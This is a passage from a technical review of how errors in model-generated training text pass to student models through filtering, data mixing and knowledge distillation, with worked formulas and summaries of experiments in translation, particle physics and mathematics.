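The table shows the results for e = 0.15, about the rate in Yang and colleagues' smaller run, and f = 0.1.

| Errors caught (r) | Share of corpus kept | Error rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.6 | 82.5% | 7.3% |
| 0.3 | 87.0% | 12.1% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 15.0% |
| 0 | 91.5% | 16.4% |

At r = 0.1, the filter rejects wrong and correct items at the same rate, so it discards a tenth of the corpus and leaves the error rate at 15%. If r is lower than f, filtering raises the error rate.

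The value of r also depends on the kind of error. Suppose that 5% of items contain random slips and another 10% contain misconceptions that the judge shares with the generator. If the judge catches 90% of the slips and none of the misconceptions, r is 0.3 and the error rate falls only to 12.1%. Misconceptions rise from two thirds of the errors before filtering to 95% afterwards, so most of the errors left in the student's training data are consistent with each other.

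A judge with the same misconception as the generator may also reject text that contradicts it. For example, if 60% of a generator's passages on paracetamol give the wrong dose, and the judge rejects 10% of those but 60% of the passages with the right dose, filtering raises the error rate from 60% to 77%.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes filters that keep only examples whose labels a strong model, or the generator itself, predicts with high confidence. If the generator does the filtering, any wrong label it predicts with high confidence stays in the data.

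Agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either is right. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), GLM-5.2 filtered generated training examples for AI agents, and GPT-6 Sol agreed with its decisions on 91% of a sample of 100. The paper cites this agreement as support for the filter, but the comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both models made.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how much models' mistakes overlap when they judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each matched trusted labels 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that they always coincided. At an error rate of 8%, this correlation means that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the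 time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

The usual way to express this loss is an effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the actual number and ρ the average correlation. By this measure, the three judges provided as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. Using different companies' models helped little, since the frontier judges shared about as many errors across companies as within one. Adjusting for the difficulty of the items, as measured by the smaller models' errors, hardly changed the correlation on this test set.

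Hossain and colleagues compared judges with one another but did not test a judge on text from a generator with known misconceptions. Their results make it likely that a judge will miss many of another model's errors, but do not give a value of r for filtering a synthetic corpus.

More varied judges can help. Errors by frontier and smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.07, so mixing them gave more independent evidence, although a majority vote of the three frontier judges was still slightly more accurate. A reference text also helps, but closed-book text comes without one. In a test with 200 text samples in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), three models judged the factual accuracy of generated continuations better when they could see the original continuation, usually written by a person.

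### Duplicates and mixing

Deduplication removes repeated wording but not repeated claims. If a generator puts the same wrong dose in a textbook chapter, a case history and a quiz, all three can remain in the corpus. In Yang and colleagues' smaller run, near-duplicates made up 0.8% of a million synthetic documents, close to the 0.7% in real text, but factual errors were eight times as common in the synthetic documents as in real text.

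Removing duplicates can also cause omissions. The *LLMpedia* pipeline treats two subjects with identical names as one. If one article links to the German city of Dresden as "Dresden" and a later article links to an American town by the same name, the town never gets its own article.

Mixing in human text dilutes the errors. The error rate of the mixture is γe′ + (1 − γ)h, where h is the error rate of the human text. Yang and colleagues' smaller run used 75 billion synthetic tokens out of 200 billion (γ = 0.375), which gives an error rate of about 6.8%, assuming documents of similar length. The larger run used 125 billion out of a trillion (γ = 0.125), which gives about 2.7%. But human text can only contradict an error if it covers the same subject, and developers often generate text because human text on that subject is scarce.

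Generated text can still make a student more accurate overall. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), adding rewritten web pages to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 23.4% to 26.6%, and its score on general knowledge from 51.3% to 54.3%. As with average loss, such scores can improve while a student learns new errors.

### A student trained on unchecked text

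Hosen's study-advice corpus had no factual filter and contained no human text. Hosen audited 40 randomly chosen training answers, using a Claude Sonnet model to look for errors and outside sources to check contested claims. Eleven answers (27.5%, 95% confidence interval 16% to 43%) contained clearly false or fabricated claims. Including less certain cases raised the count to 16 (40%, interval 26% to 55%). Typical errors were invented minimum scores and statistics attributed to real organisations.

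Forty answers are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The audit also relied on a single judge, and no human checked its verdicts on individual answers, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Hosen fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,274 of the conversations and compared it with the unmodified model on 50 held-out prompts. The student's answers were more similar to Gemini's. But a judge from the same Claude family, which did not know which model wrote each answer, preferred the unmodified model on 23 prompts and the student on 9, with 18 ties. The unmodified model's accuracy score averaged 2.14 out of 3, and the student's averaged 1.74. The unmodified model declined to answer or hedged on only two prompts and the student on one, so caution does not explain the difference.

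The judge gave the two models different accuracy scores on 18 prompts, and the unmodified model scored higher on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive cases against official and other authoritative sources and found four in which the student made a false claim and the unmodified model did not. The student wrote that international students in Australia can join Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after six months. They generally cannot, and their visas require separate health cover. A training answer had made the same mistake but gave the waiting period as 12 months.

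The student also explained how to apply for a Bachelor of Medicine at Stanford, a degree that does not exist, and the corpus had similarly described other non-existent programmes. It listed scholarships for Brazilians in Bangladesh that Hosen could not confirm, and a training answer on that subject had wrongly included Brazil in the Commonwealth. Its fourth error was to say that Harvard Medical School requires the GRE, a general admissions test for graduate study. This error matches the corpus least closely, because the corpus example Hosen cites is the invented data science programme at the same school.

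The unmodified model is a suitable baseline student, so the comparison is good evidence that fine-tuning made the advice less reliable, though Hosen trained only one student. It is less certain that errors in the training text were responsible. The experiment had no clean teacher, so even correct answers in Gemini's confident style might have led the student to invent facts. Hosen proposes comparing the two models on prompts for which the related training answers are known to be right or wrong. If the student does worse only where those answers are wrong, that would be evidence that the errors caused the decline.

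## Which teacher errors a student learns

A student can train on text with many wrong doses for a drug and still learn the right one, as long as the wrong doses differ from each other and the right one appears more often than any of them. Random errors tend to cancel out, but extra samples only repeat a systematic error. Two corpora with the same error rate can therefore teach a student very different numbers of mistakes.

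### Bias and noise in a simple student

The effect is easiest to calculate in linear regression, where the student fits a straight line, or its equivalent in several dimensions, to the teacher's noisy answers. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, prove that the student's expected squared error is

E = (1/m)‖X_test(θ_T − θ*)‖² + (σ_T²/m) tr[X_test(XᵀX)⁻¹X_testᵀ] + σ_η²

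Here m is the number of test questions, X and X_test are the training and test inputs, and θ* and θ_T are the true coefficients and the teacher's coefficients. The variances of the random noise in the teacher's answers and the test answers are σ_T² and σ_η², and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term with θ_T − θ* measures the teacher's bias and does not depend on the amount of training data. The term with σ_T² comes from the teacher's noise and shrinks as the training data grow. The σ_η² term comes from noise in the test answers, which no student could predict.

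To prove this, Cui and Pei put the teacher's answers into the least-squares formula. The student's coefficients then equal the teacher's plus a weighted sum of the noise. Because the noise averages to zero, the products of bias and noise drop out of the expected squared error, leaving three separate terms.

Take a case with one variable. The true relation is y = x, so the true slope is 1. The teacher answers 1.1x plus random noise with a variance of 1, and the student sees n examples whose inputs have an average square of 1. The student's slope is then 1.1 plus an error of typical size 1/√n. Leaving out the unpredictable noise in the test answers, its squared error is about

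0.1² + 1/n = 0.01 + 1/n

The student's error is 0.11 with 10 examples, nearly all of it from noise. With 100 examples it is 0.02, half from noise and half from the teacher's bias. With 10,000 it is 0.0101, 99% of it from the bias. The error never falls below 0.01, because more data only brings the student's slope closer to 1.1.

Developers can also ask the teacher each question several times. Cui and Pei prove that averaging k independent responses divides the variance of the noise by k. In the example, the error becomes 0.01 + 1/(kn), so five responses to each of 100 questions reduce it from 0.02 to 0.012. Averaging does not reduce the bias, because it is the same in every response.

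Cui and Pei also tried this with language models, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to teach the even smaller DistilGPT2 to answer biomedical questions. They scored how similar the student's answers were to reference answers, with 1 as the maximum. The average score was 0.319 after training on one response per question, 0.353 after training on five, and 0.365 with a method that averaged the five. They interpret the increase as a reduction in hallucination, but the measure compares the general meaning of two texts, so it could give a high score to an answer that is correct except for the dose.

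### Using the teacher to estimate the student's mistakes

*Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proves a similar limit for a more flexible type of regression. The teacher smooths its estimates too much, by the same amount regardless of how much data it has. A student that matches this teacher's answers directly can have an error above a fixed constant at any sample size, even with the best possible tuning.

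Their alternative, residual-as-teacher, uses the same biased teacher to estimate the student's errors. The student makes predictions for cases with known answers, and the teacher learns to predict the remaining errors, called residuals. The student then uses these estimates to correct its predictions, and the process repeats.

Suppose that the teacher in the one-variable example, where the true slope is 1, inflates every slope it estimates by 10%. A student that starts with a slope of 0 is 1 too low. The teacher estimates this gap as 1.1, so the student moves to 1.1. The student is now 0.1 too high, which the teacher estimates as 0.11, so the student moves to 0.99. The next round takes it to 1.001. Each round removes nine tenths of the remaining error, because the teacher's bias applies only to that error.

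Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that, for the same problems in which direct matching leaves a constant error, the residual method's error falls towards zero as the sample grows, at the best rate any method could achieve. Their simulations showed the same pattern in settings the proof does not cover, including neural networks. However, the method needs correct answers for at least some cases and a teacher that developers can retrain on the student's errors, so developers who have only a teacher's text cannot use it.

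### How often a language model repeats a wrong answer

Language models choose tokens instead of fitting a line, and developers train them by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training text. Here p is the probability the student gave to the actual next token. Minimising cross-entropy is the same as maximising the sum of log probabilities, which is the pretraining objective.

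Consider a question with one right and one wrong answer, where a share w of the relevant training text gives the wrong one. If the student gives the wrong answer with probability p, its average loss on the question is

−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = w. A student that matches its data therefore gives the wrong answer exactly as often as the text does. If the text is a mixture, with a synthetic share γ, and the error rates on this question are q in the synthetic text and h in the human text, then

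P(wrong) = γq + (1 − γ)h

Suppose that q = 0.8 and h = 0.1. With sampled decoding, the student's error rate rises steadily with γ. With greedy decoding it gives whichever answer is more probable, so it switches from right to wrong when P(wrong) passes one half, at

γ = (0.5 − h)/(q − h) = 0.4/0.7 ≈ 57%

| Synthetic share (γ) | Wrong with sampled decoding | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | right |
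| 30% | 31% | right |
| 50% | 45% | right |
| 60% | 52% | wrong |
| 80% | 66% | wrong |
| 100% | 80% | wrong |

As with the paracetamol doses described earlier, greedy decoding amplifies a majority error and hides a minority one. At γ = 50%, nearly half of all sampled answers are wrong, but a test with greedy decoding shows no errors.

This calculation assumes that the student has enough capacity and training to match the proportions in its data, and that it starts without a preference from earlier training. It also assumes that the student can't distinguish synthetic from human text. If the two differ in style, the student could learn to give the wrong answer in one style and the right answer in the other. Finally, γ must be the synthetic share of the text on this question, which can be close to 100% for a rare disease even if most of the corpus is human text.

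The threshold of one half also depends on there being only two answers. If a student assigns a probability of 30% to the right answer and 10% to each of seven wrong answers, greedy decoding produces the right one, although 70% of the text is wrong.

The formula covers only errors the student copies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that a well-trained model will make some errors even if its training text contains none, because it has to fit the distribution of the text.

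For the same reason, a corpus's error rate alone isn't enough to predict a student's error rate. Suppose two synthetic corpora are each 15% wrong, about the rate in the smaller run of Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining. In the first, the teacher has a 15% chance of error every time it answers a question, while in the second it always gives the same wrong answer to 15% of the questions and answers the rest correctly. With greedy decoding, an ideal student makes no errors after training on the first corpus but gets 15% of the questions wrong after training on the second. With sampled decoding, it is wrong 15% of the time after training on either corpus.

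### Experiments with contradictory answers

Real students only partly follow this model. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

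Krestnikov compared the probability a student assigned to the correct solution with the total probability it assigned to every wrong solution the error generator could have written. A student that only matched frequencies would assign 50% to the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned it 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of every size assigned it between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Results were similar for models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, at 55% to 57% for random errors and about 50% for the consistent rule.

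Training therefore favoured correct solutions slightly when errors were random and not at all when they were consistent. One exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem. With that rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one makes the preference for correct answers look much stronger, because wrong answers that differ from each other split their probability. Krestnikov showed this by increasing the number of false rules and choosing one at random for each problem. With one rule, the smallest model rated the correct solution above the wrong one in 47% of pairs. This rose to 79% with two rules and 90% with ten. But the correct solution's share of the total probability was 48% with one or two rules and fell to 39% with ten.

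With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter model also solved more new problems after training on random errors (52.8%) than after training on the consistent rule (35.5%).

An error can be systematic even when the wrong answer varies, if a student can work out the pattern. In a further test with the larger models, one digit in the problem determined which wrong answer the corpus gave. The correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%, though the correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that the digit selected.

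Krestnikov also varied how common the false rule was. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. An ideal student would prefer it in every pair both times, so the switch from right to wrong is more gradual in practice than the formula implies. All these results come from mathematical problems with a clear set of possible errors, and the models are far smaller than the ones companies deploy.

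### Several teachers

If several teachers contribute equal amounts of text, a student that matches its data gives each answer as often as the teachers do on average. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that with ordinary sampling such a student cannot on average do better than its best teacher. It can do better at a low temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely outputs. At temperature zero, the student always chooses its most likely answer (greedy decoding), which works like a majority vote among the teachers. A student can also outdo a single teacher this way if the teacher usually gives the best answer and its mistakes are random.

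Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models with 50 million parameters on records of human chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were not varied enough, and they found that stronger players choose from a narrower range of moves in common positions.

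The vote helps only to the extent that teachers make different mistakes. Suppose each teacher is consistently wrong on 20% of two-answer questions. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong on a given question falls quickly as the number of teachers grows. Now suppose all teachers share a misconception on 10% of the questions and make independent errors on the rest, with each still wrong on 20% overall. The table gives the error rate of an ideal student with greedy decoding.

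| Number of teachers | Independent errors | Half of each teacher's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% |

The shared misconceptions keep the student's error rate from falling below 10%, just as the teacher's bias sets a minimum error in regression. With sampled decoding, the student is wrong 20% of the time in every row, because averaging the teachers does not change their average error rate. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes when used as judges, which suggests that the case with shared errors is more realistic.

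### Training on the text of a teacher with a known error

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teachers to make a specific error and measured how much of it passed to their students. The task was to score eight items, such as products found by a shopping query, and return the scores as a JSON list. Li and colleagues removed the last item from 20% of the lists in each teacher's training data. The trained teachers left out the last item in 19% to 22% of their sampled answers. Before distillation, their students made this error at most once in 808 samples.

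The experiments used models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3 families. The students had between 0.8 and 7 billion parameters, and the teachers had between 4 and 32 billion.

Sequence-level distillation, in which the student trains on answers sampled from the teacher, was the case closest to a synthetic corpus. These students ended 19.2% to 23.2% of their lists early, about as often as their teachers. This agrees with the formula for a student that matches its data, with γ = 1 and q ≈ 0.2. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a different error, a duplicated item ID in the middle of the list, in two of the families. The teachers made this error in 20.1% and 18.8% of samples, and their students in 18.5% and 21.3%.

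These students started from general pretrained models that had not yet learned the task. A Qwen3 student that could already do the task correctly also learned the early ending when it trained on the teacher's samples. After 42 training steps, its error rate had risen by 10.1 percentage points, or by 18.7 points at ten times the learning rate (which controls the size of each step).

### When the teacher grades the student's own text

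In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades each token by the probability it assigns to that token. The student therefore gets feedback in the contexts that its own writing creates. Developers need access to the teacher's probabilities, so they cannot use this method with a teacher that returns only text.

The grading can pull the student towards the teacher in two ways, which differ in how they measure the gap between the two models. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a token v, then

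forward KL = Σ T(v) log[T(v)/S(v)]

reverse KL = Σ S(v) log[S(v)/T(v)]

with the sum over all possible tokens. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so a student pays a high price for neglecting something the teacher often writes. Reverse KL weights it by the student's probability, so a token that the student almost never writes hardly counts. Cross-entropy training on a teacher's text is a form of forward KL, since the teacher's choices determine which tokens the student learns from.

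Li and colleagues compared the two directions in pairs of runs that had the same starting student, teacher, prompts, optimiser and number of steps. The student wrote the answers in both directions. The table shows how much the early-ending error had increased after 42 steps, in percentage points, alongside the results of sequence-level distillation.

| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Sequence-level distillation | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
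|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | 19.4% | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3, 3B and 8B | 21.8% | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B and 9B | 22.0% | 20.5 | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B and 9B | 22.0% | 23.2 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B and 9B | 22.0% | 22.6 | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | 20.8% | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

Forward KL raised the error rate by 13 to 23 points, and reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points in every case. The result was similar across teachers that made the error in 2% to 78% of their answers. Students still learned other things through reverse KL. In the Qwen3 pair, it brought the student's item scores closer to the teacher's than forward KL did, but left the student's decision to end the list almost unchanged.

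Another error they tested resembles a factual mistake. They taught a Qwen3 teacher to sometimes write database queries for two results instead of one, which leaves the query valid but changes the answer. The teacher made this error in 12.9% of the queries where it was possible. After 42 training steps on prompts that all involved this choice, the forward-KL student made the error in 13.5% of queries, and the reverse-KL student made it in none of 1,700 samples. On ordinary prompts, where only one in eight involved the choice, the forward-KL student needed 84 steps to reach a similar rate.

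A student can also learn to make the same kind of error as its teacher without copying the specific error. Another teacher sometimes wrote a made-up item ID ten tokens long. The forward-KL student wrote made-up IDs in 12.3% of its samples, but never the teacher's, so an auditor searching for the teacher's exact string would have found nothing. In this kind of training, the student learns the later tokens of the false ID only after it has written the first wrong token itself.

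### Why reverse KL neglects rare errors

Both forms of KL are zero only when student and teacher match, so in principle both end with the student making the teacher's error. What differs is how fast the student gets there. Let p be the student's probability of making the error at a given point and q the teacher's. The student's log-odds are logit p = log[p/(1 − p)], which rise as the error becomes more likely. With η for the learning rate, Li and colleagues calculate that each visit to this point changes the log-odds by

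forward KL: 2η(q − p)

reverse KL: 2ηp(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

The factor p in the formula for reverse KL is the student's own probability of making the error. For a teacher with q = 0.2 and a student with p = 0.0007, the initial push per unit of learning rate is about 0.4 under forward KL and 0.008 under reverse KL, nearly fifty times smaller. The push is so small under reverse KL because the training signal comes from what the student writes, and this student would write the error only about once in 1,400 visits. For a student that already makes the error 10% of the time, the push is 0.20 under forward KL and 0.15 under reverse KL, a much smaller difference.

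Li and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the gradient, which determines the direction and size of each parameter update. They computed reverse KL over every possible token, which rules out that the student had simply failed to sample the error. At the point where the list could end early, they increased the strength of the reverse-KL gradient to that of forward KL without changing its direction. They changed nothing elsewhere in the text.

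That change was enough to pass on the error. The Qwen3 students made it in 818 of 4,000 samples, compared with 2 of 4,000 without the change. The Llama students made it in 584 of 2,424 samples, compared with none without the change. On Qwen3, just tripling the reverse-KL gradient at the critical decision raised the error rate by 7.2 points. Weakening the forward-KL gradient there to the strength of reverse KL cut the transfer by about half on Qwen3 and stopped it on Llama. Reverse KL therefore did not pass on the error because its signal at the critical decision was too weak. On Qwen3, however, forward KL also passed on some of the error through training at other points.

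A small amount of forward KL also removes the protection. When Li and colleagues mixed 5% forward KL with 95% reverse KL, the Qwen3 students' error rate rose by 9.6 points.

### When reverse KL only delays the error

In longer runs, some reverse-KL students did learn to end the list early. After 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs made the error in 17% to 20% of samples, close to the teacher's rate, while the other five made it in at most one sample in 800. The runs differed only in their random seed. The version of reverse KL that takes every token into account passed on the error in all five of its runs. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 runs acquired the error and kept it, but only one of 24 Llama runs did. The formula for reverse KL did not predict these late transfers, and Li and colleagues use the formula to explain the direction of the effect but not its speed.

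The protection also depends on the student almost never making the error at the start. Qwen3 students that made it in 0.05% of samples gained 1.0 point in 42 steps, while those that made it in 0.11% gained 11.7 points. For the largest Qwen3.5 student, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%. A developer would need thousands of samples to tell such students apart.

An error can also spread when training changes a more common decision, such as when to end a list. Li and colleagues prepared a Qwen3 student that often wrote too many items but never too few. Reverse KL training with a teacher that made the early-ending error corrected the overlong lists by teaching the student to stop sooner, but 9.0% of the student's samples then ended too early. A clean teacher, trained on complete lists, corrected the overlong lists equally well, and under 0.1% of its student's samples ended too early. The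 early endings therefore came from the teacher's error, not from the correction itself.

Some developers use a version of reverse KL that pushes the student past the teacher, in the direction in which the teacher differs from the student. This version usually did not pass on errors that the student lacked, but it amplified errors that were already spreading. In Qwen3 students that began with a 1.3% error rate, ordinary reverse KL raised the rate by 19.8 percentage points, while this version raised it by 48.1 points, to far above the teacher's rate.

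All the errors that Li and colleagues injected depend on a single choice of token or begin with one, and most concern format. They also trained a student with reverse KL on mathematics, using about 57 times the training budget of the main experiments. Among phrases typical of the teacher that never appeared in 1,024 of the student's answers before training, training closed 97% of the gap between how often the student and the teacher used the median phrase. Reverse KL therefore cannot be relied on to keep a student from learning its teacher's habits in general.

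### Errors that greedy evaluation missed

Many standard tests use greedy decoding because it gives the same answer every time. The teachers in these experiments ended the list early in about a fifth of their samples, but their greedy answers remained valid. The Qwen3 students inherited both behaviours. After sequence-level distillation, 19.8% of their sampled lists ended early, while 100% of their greedy answers were valid. After forward KL, 13.4% of sampled lists ended early and 99.7% of greedy answers were valid. Greedy tests would therefore miss an error that users would encounter in a product that samples its answers.

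The other families were less predictable. After forward KL, the share of valid greedy answers fell to 91.5–94.3% for Llama and to about 90% for Olmo 3, where the highest possible score was 95.3%. Greedy tests may therefore give some warning of the error, but they do not measure how often it occurs in sampled text.

The scoring method can also hide errors. Developers often save several versions of a student during training and keep the one with the best score. Li and colleagues looked at 13 groups of saved versions, each with both healthy and failing ones. When they calculated a ranking score only on answers that a program could read, the version with the best score was a failing one in 62% of the groups (95% confidence interval 32% to 86%), compared with an expected 30% for a random choice. The score left out the invalid answers, which showed the problem. When they included invalid answers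 and scored them as zero, the version with the best score on the same measure was healthy in all 13 groups.

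## Measured errors in students trained on generated text

The *ErrOPD* experiments tracked errors that the researchers had planted. An ordinary teacher's errors are harder to track, because a student may copy some, avoid others and make new ones. Researchers have measured these outcomes in translation, particle physics, mathematics and medicine.

### Memorised and repetitive translations

Developers of translation software often train a small, fast student on the output of a large teacher. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, examined what students pick up from this training besides the ability to translate. They tested German and English in both directions, Polish and English in both directions, and French to German. Each teacher trained on 12 to 48 million sentences with human translations, then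 translated the same sentences. The student trained on the teacher's translations, and a baseline student of the same size trained on the human ones.

On standard quality measures, the teachers did best, followed by the students and then the baseline students. But the students had memorised more than the baseline students. In extractive memorisation, a model reproduces a translation from the training data when given at most three quarters of the source sentence. For example, one teacher and its student both produced "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" when the shortened Polish source no longer contained the words for football. Among translations that a model reproduced exactly, extractive memorisation was on average 57% more common in students than in baseline students.

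This is surprising because the students saw only the 18.4% of human translations that the teacher had reproduced word for word, while the baseline students saw all of them. Wording that originated with the teacher made up 59% of the students' memorised examples. One student added the web address AmarillasLatinas.net to a translation even when the source broke off before the address. Its teacher did not do so in the same test, so the student had learned a new fault from the teacher's text.

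Students were also more prone than baseline students to hallucinations in which the same two words recur at least ten times. They produced 31% more of these on average, though the increase varied widely and did not occur in Polish-to-English translation. Teachers produced the fewest, so students had not simply copied the teachers' rate. In another kind of hallucination, a model gives the same translation for at least five different sentences. Teachers did this most, and students did it about 14% more than baseline students.

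The worst sentence pairs in the corpus gave the opposite result. One French line about a cheese from the Hamel dairy had a German translation about an expensive cheese made from donkey's milk. On such low-quality pairs, the students translated better than the baseline students, which did better than the teachers.

Both results can hold because they concern different sentences. When the human translation is nonsense, the teacher often writes a sensible one instead, and the student learns from that. The student is also too small to memorise as much nonsense as the teacher. But when the teacher has memorised a phrase, it repeats the phrase in its translations, and the student learns it from them. Generated translations tend to be more uniform than human ones, which may make it easier for a student to complete them from a fragment. Students copied very little from translations to which the teacher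 had given a low probability.

Dankers and Raunak then fine-tuned each teacher for just 200 steps before it generated the training text. They selected 500,000 sentences for which the teacher nearly reproduced the human translation and gave its own version a high probability, so they needed no outside measure of quality. Repetitive hallucinations fell by 59% in the resulting students, and translation quality hardly changed. Fine-tuning on 500,000 random sentences raised these hallucinations by about 10%. Extractive memorisation fell by 24% with the selected sentences and 12% with the random ones, but both figures varied too much between language pairs to show which was better.

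### Mistakes copied and removed in particle physics

Mistakes are easier to count when every example has a known right answer. At the Large Hadron Collider, classifiers pick out the few jets (narrow sprays of particles) that come from a top quark. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained five small students with each of six teachers, plus baseline students with no teacher. The distilled students learned from the teacher's probabilities and, with less weight, from the true labels.

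The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it accepted half of the top-quark jets. They then counted how many of about 200,000 background jets it wrongly accepted. The table shows three of the 30 pairs. The number before each arrow is the baseline student's mistake count, and the number after it is the distilled student's.

| Teacher → student | Mistakes the teacher also makes | Other mistakes | All mistakes |
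|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ParT → Transformer | 211 → 235 | 303 → 100 | 514 → 335 |
| L-GATr → ParT | 283 → 289 | 243 → 105 | 526 → 394 |
| ParT → LorentzNet | 311 → 378 | 178 → 76 | 489 → 454 |

In each of the 30 pairs, distillation added between 6 and 67 of the teacher's mistakes and removed between 74 and 203 other mistakes. No student ended up with more mistakes than its baseline.

The first row also shows that a student can share its teacher's mistakes without having learned most of them from it. The fine-tuned ParT teacher makes about 310 such mistakes, and its distilled student repeats 235 of them. But a model trained without a teacher repeats 211, presumably because those jets are hard to classify, so only about 24 are due to the teacher. A further comparison confirms that the extra mistakes come from the teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, students were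 more likely to accept it if their own teacher did.

Agarwal and colleagues ranked the jets of each class by the probability the teacher gave to the right answer and split them into ten equal groups to see how inheritance depended on the teacher's confidence. In the groups where this probability was highest, students agreed with the teacher even without distillation. In most of the others, distillation moved students towards the teacher and improved their predictions. The exception was the lowest group of top-quark jets, where the teacher misclassified about half as background. The baseline student did better than the teacher on this group, and distillation moved the student towards the teacher's mistakes.

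The jet study and the translation study define "confidence" differently, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that students in the translation study copied little from low-confidence output. Dankers and Raunak used the probability that the teacher gave to its own translation, right or wrong. In the jet study, a low value means that the teacher gave a high probability to the wrong answer.

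A student also needs enough capacity to inherit anything from its teacher. The smallest student's predictions, from a model with about a thousand parameters, were as far from its teacher's with distillation as without it. Distillation removed more mistakes than it added, but this may not hold for a synthetic corpus, because these students also had the true labels, which a student trained only on a teacher's text lacks.

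### Wrong solutions that did little harm

Developers who train a student on worked solutions usually discard those with a wrong final answer. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained some students only on wrong solutions and others only on right ones. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematical problems, and 22,222 of these solutions reached the right answer while 25,778 did not. The students trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones, and 94.7% of their improvement over the untrained model. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the two groups typically differed by about one percentage point.

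Yu and colleagues also tested students on the problems in their training data. One student solved about 13% of these problems before training and 34.6% after training on wrong solutions, compared with 36.4% after training on right ones. Its score should have fallen if it had memorised the wrong answers. The researchers conclude that students mainly learn to work through a problem step by step, using knowledge they already have.

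A student can improve by training on a weaker teacher's wrong solutions. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 30.71% to 43.77% after training on wrong solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Correctness still helped somewhat, since a 14-billion-parameter student of another teacher scored 50.28% after training on wrong solutions and 53.53% after training on right ones.

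In some tests, model-generated solutions with wrong final answers made better training data than correct solutions written by people. *Shape of Thought* (2025) says one reason such solutions are useful is that they can be partly correct. A solution with one mistake in ten steps still has nine good steps. The paper also suggests that a model learns more easily from a similar model's solutions than from human ones. Mistakes that vary between attempts also partly cancel out.

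Students can also tolerate some false steps. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports no significant loss of accuracy in Qwen3-4B when 5% to 20% of the steps in its training data were corrupted. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) found little effect on two-step deductions when fewer than 20% of steps were false. When more than 20% were false in both steps, students almost lost the ability to solve new problems.

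### Wrong steps that spread

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), Misra, Vinod and Dai added errors to correct solutions of school mathematics problems. They used six kinds of error that a model had made, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step, and a script carried each error through to the final answer. Other versions kept the right answer after wrong steps, or put a wrong answer after right ones. As the share of corrupted solutions rose to 100%, the average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter student fell from 43.61% to 13.80%. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.

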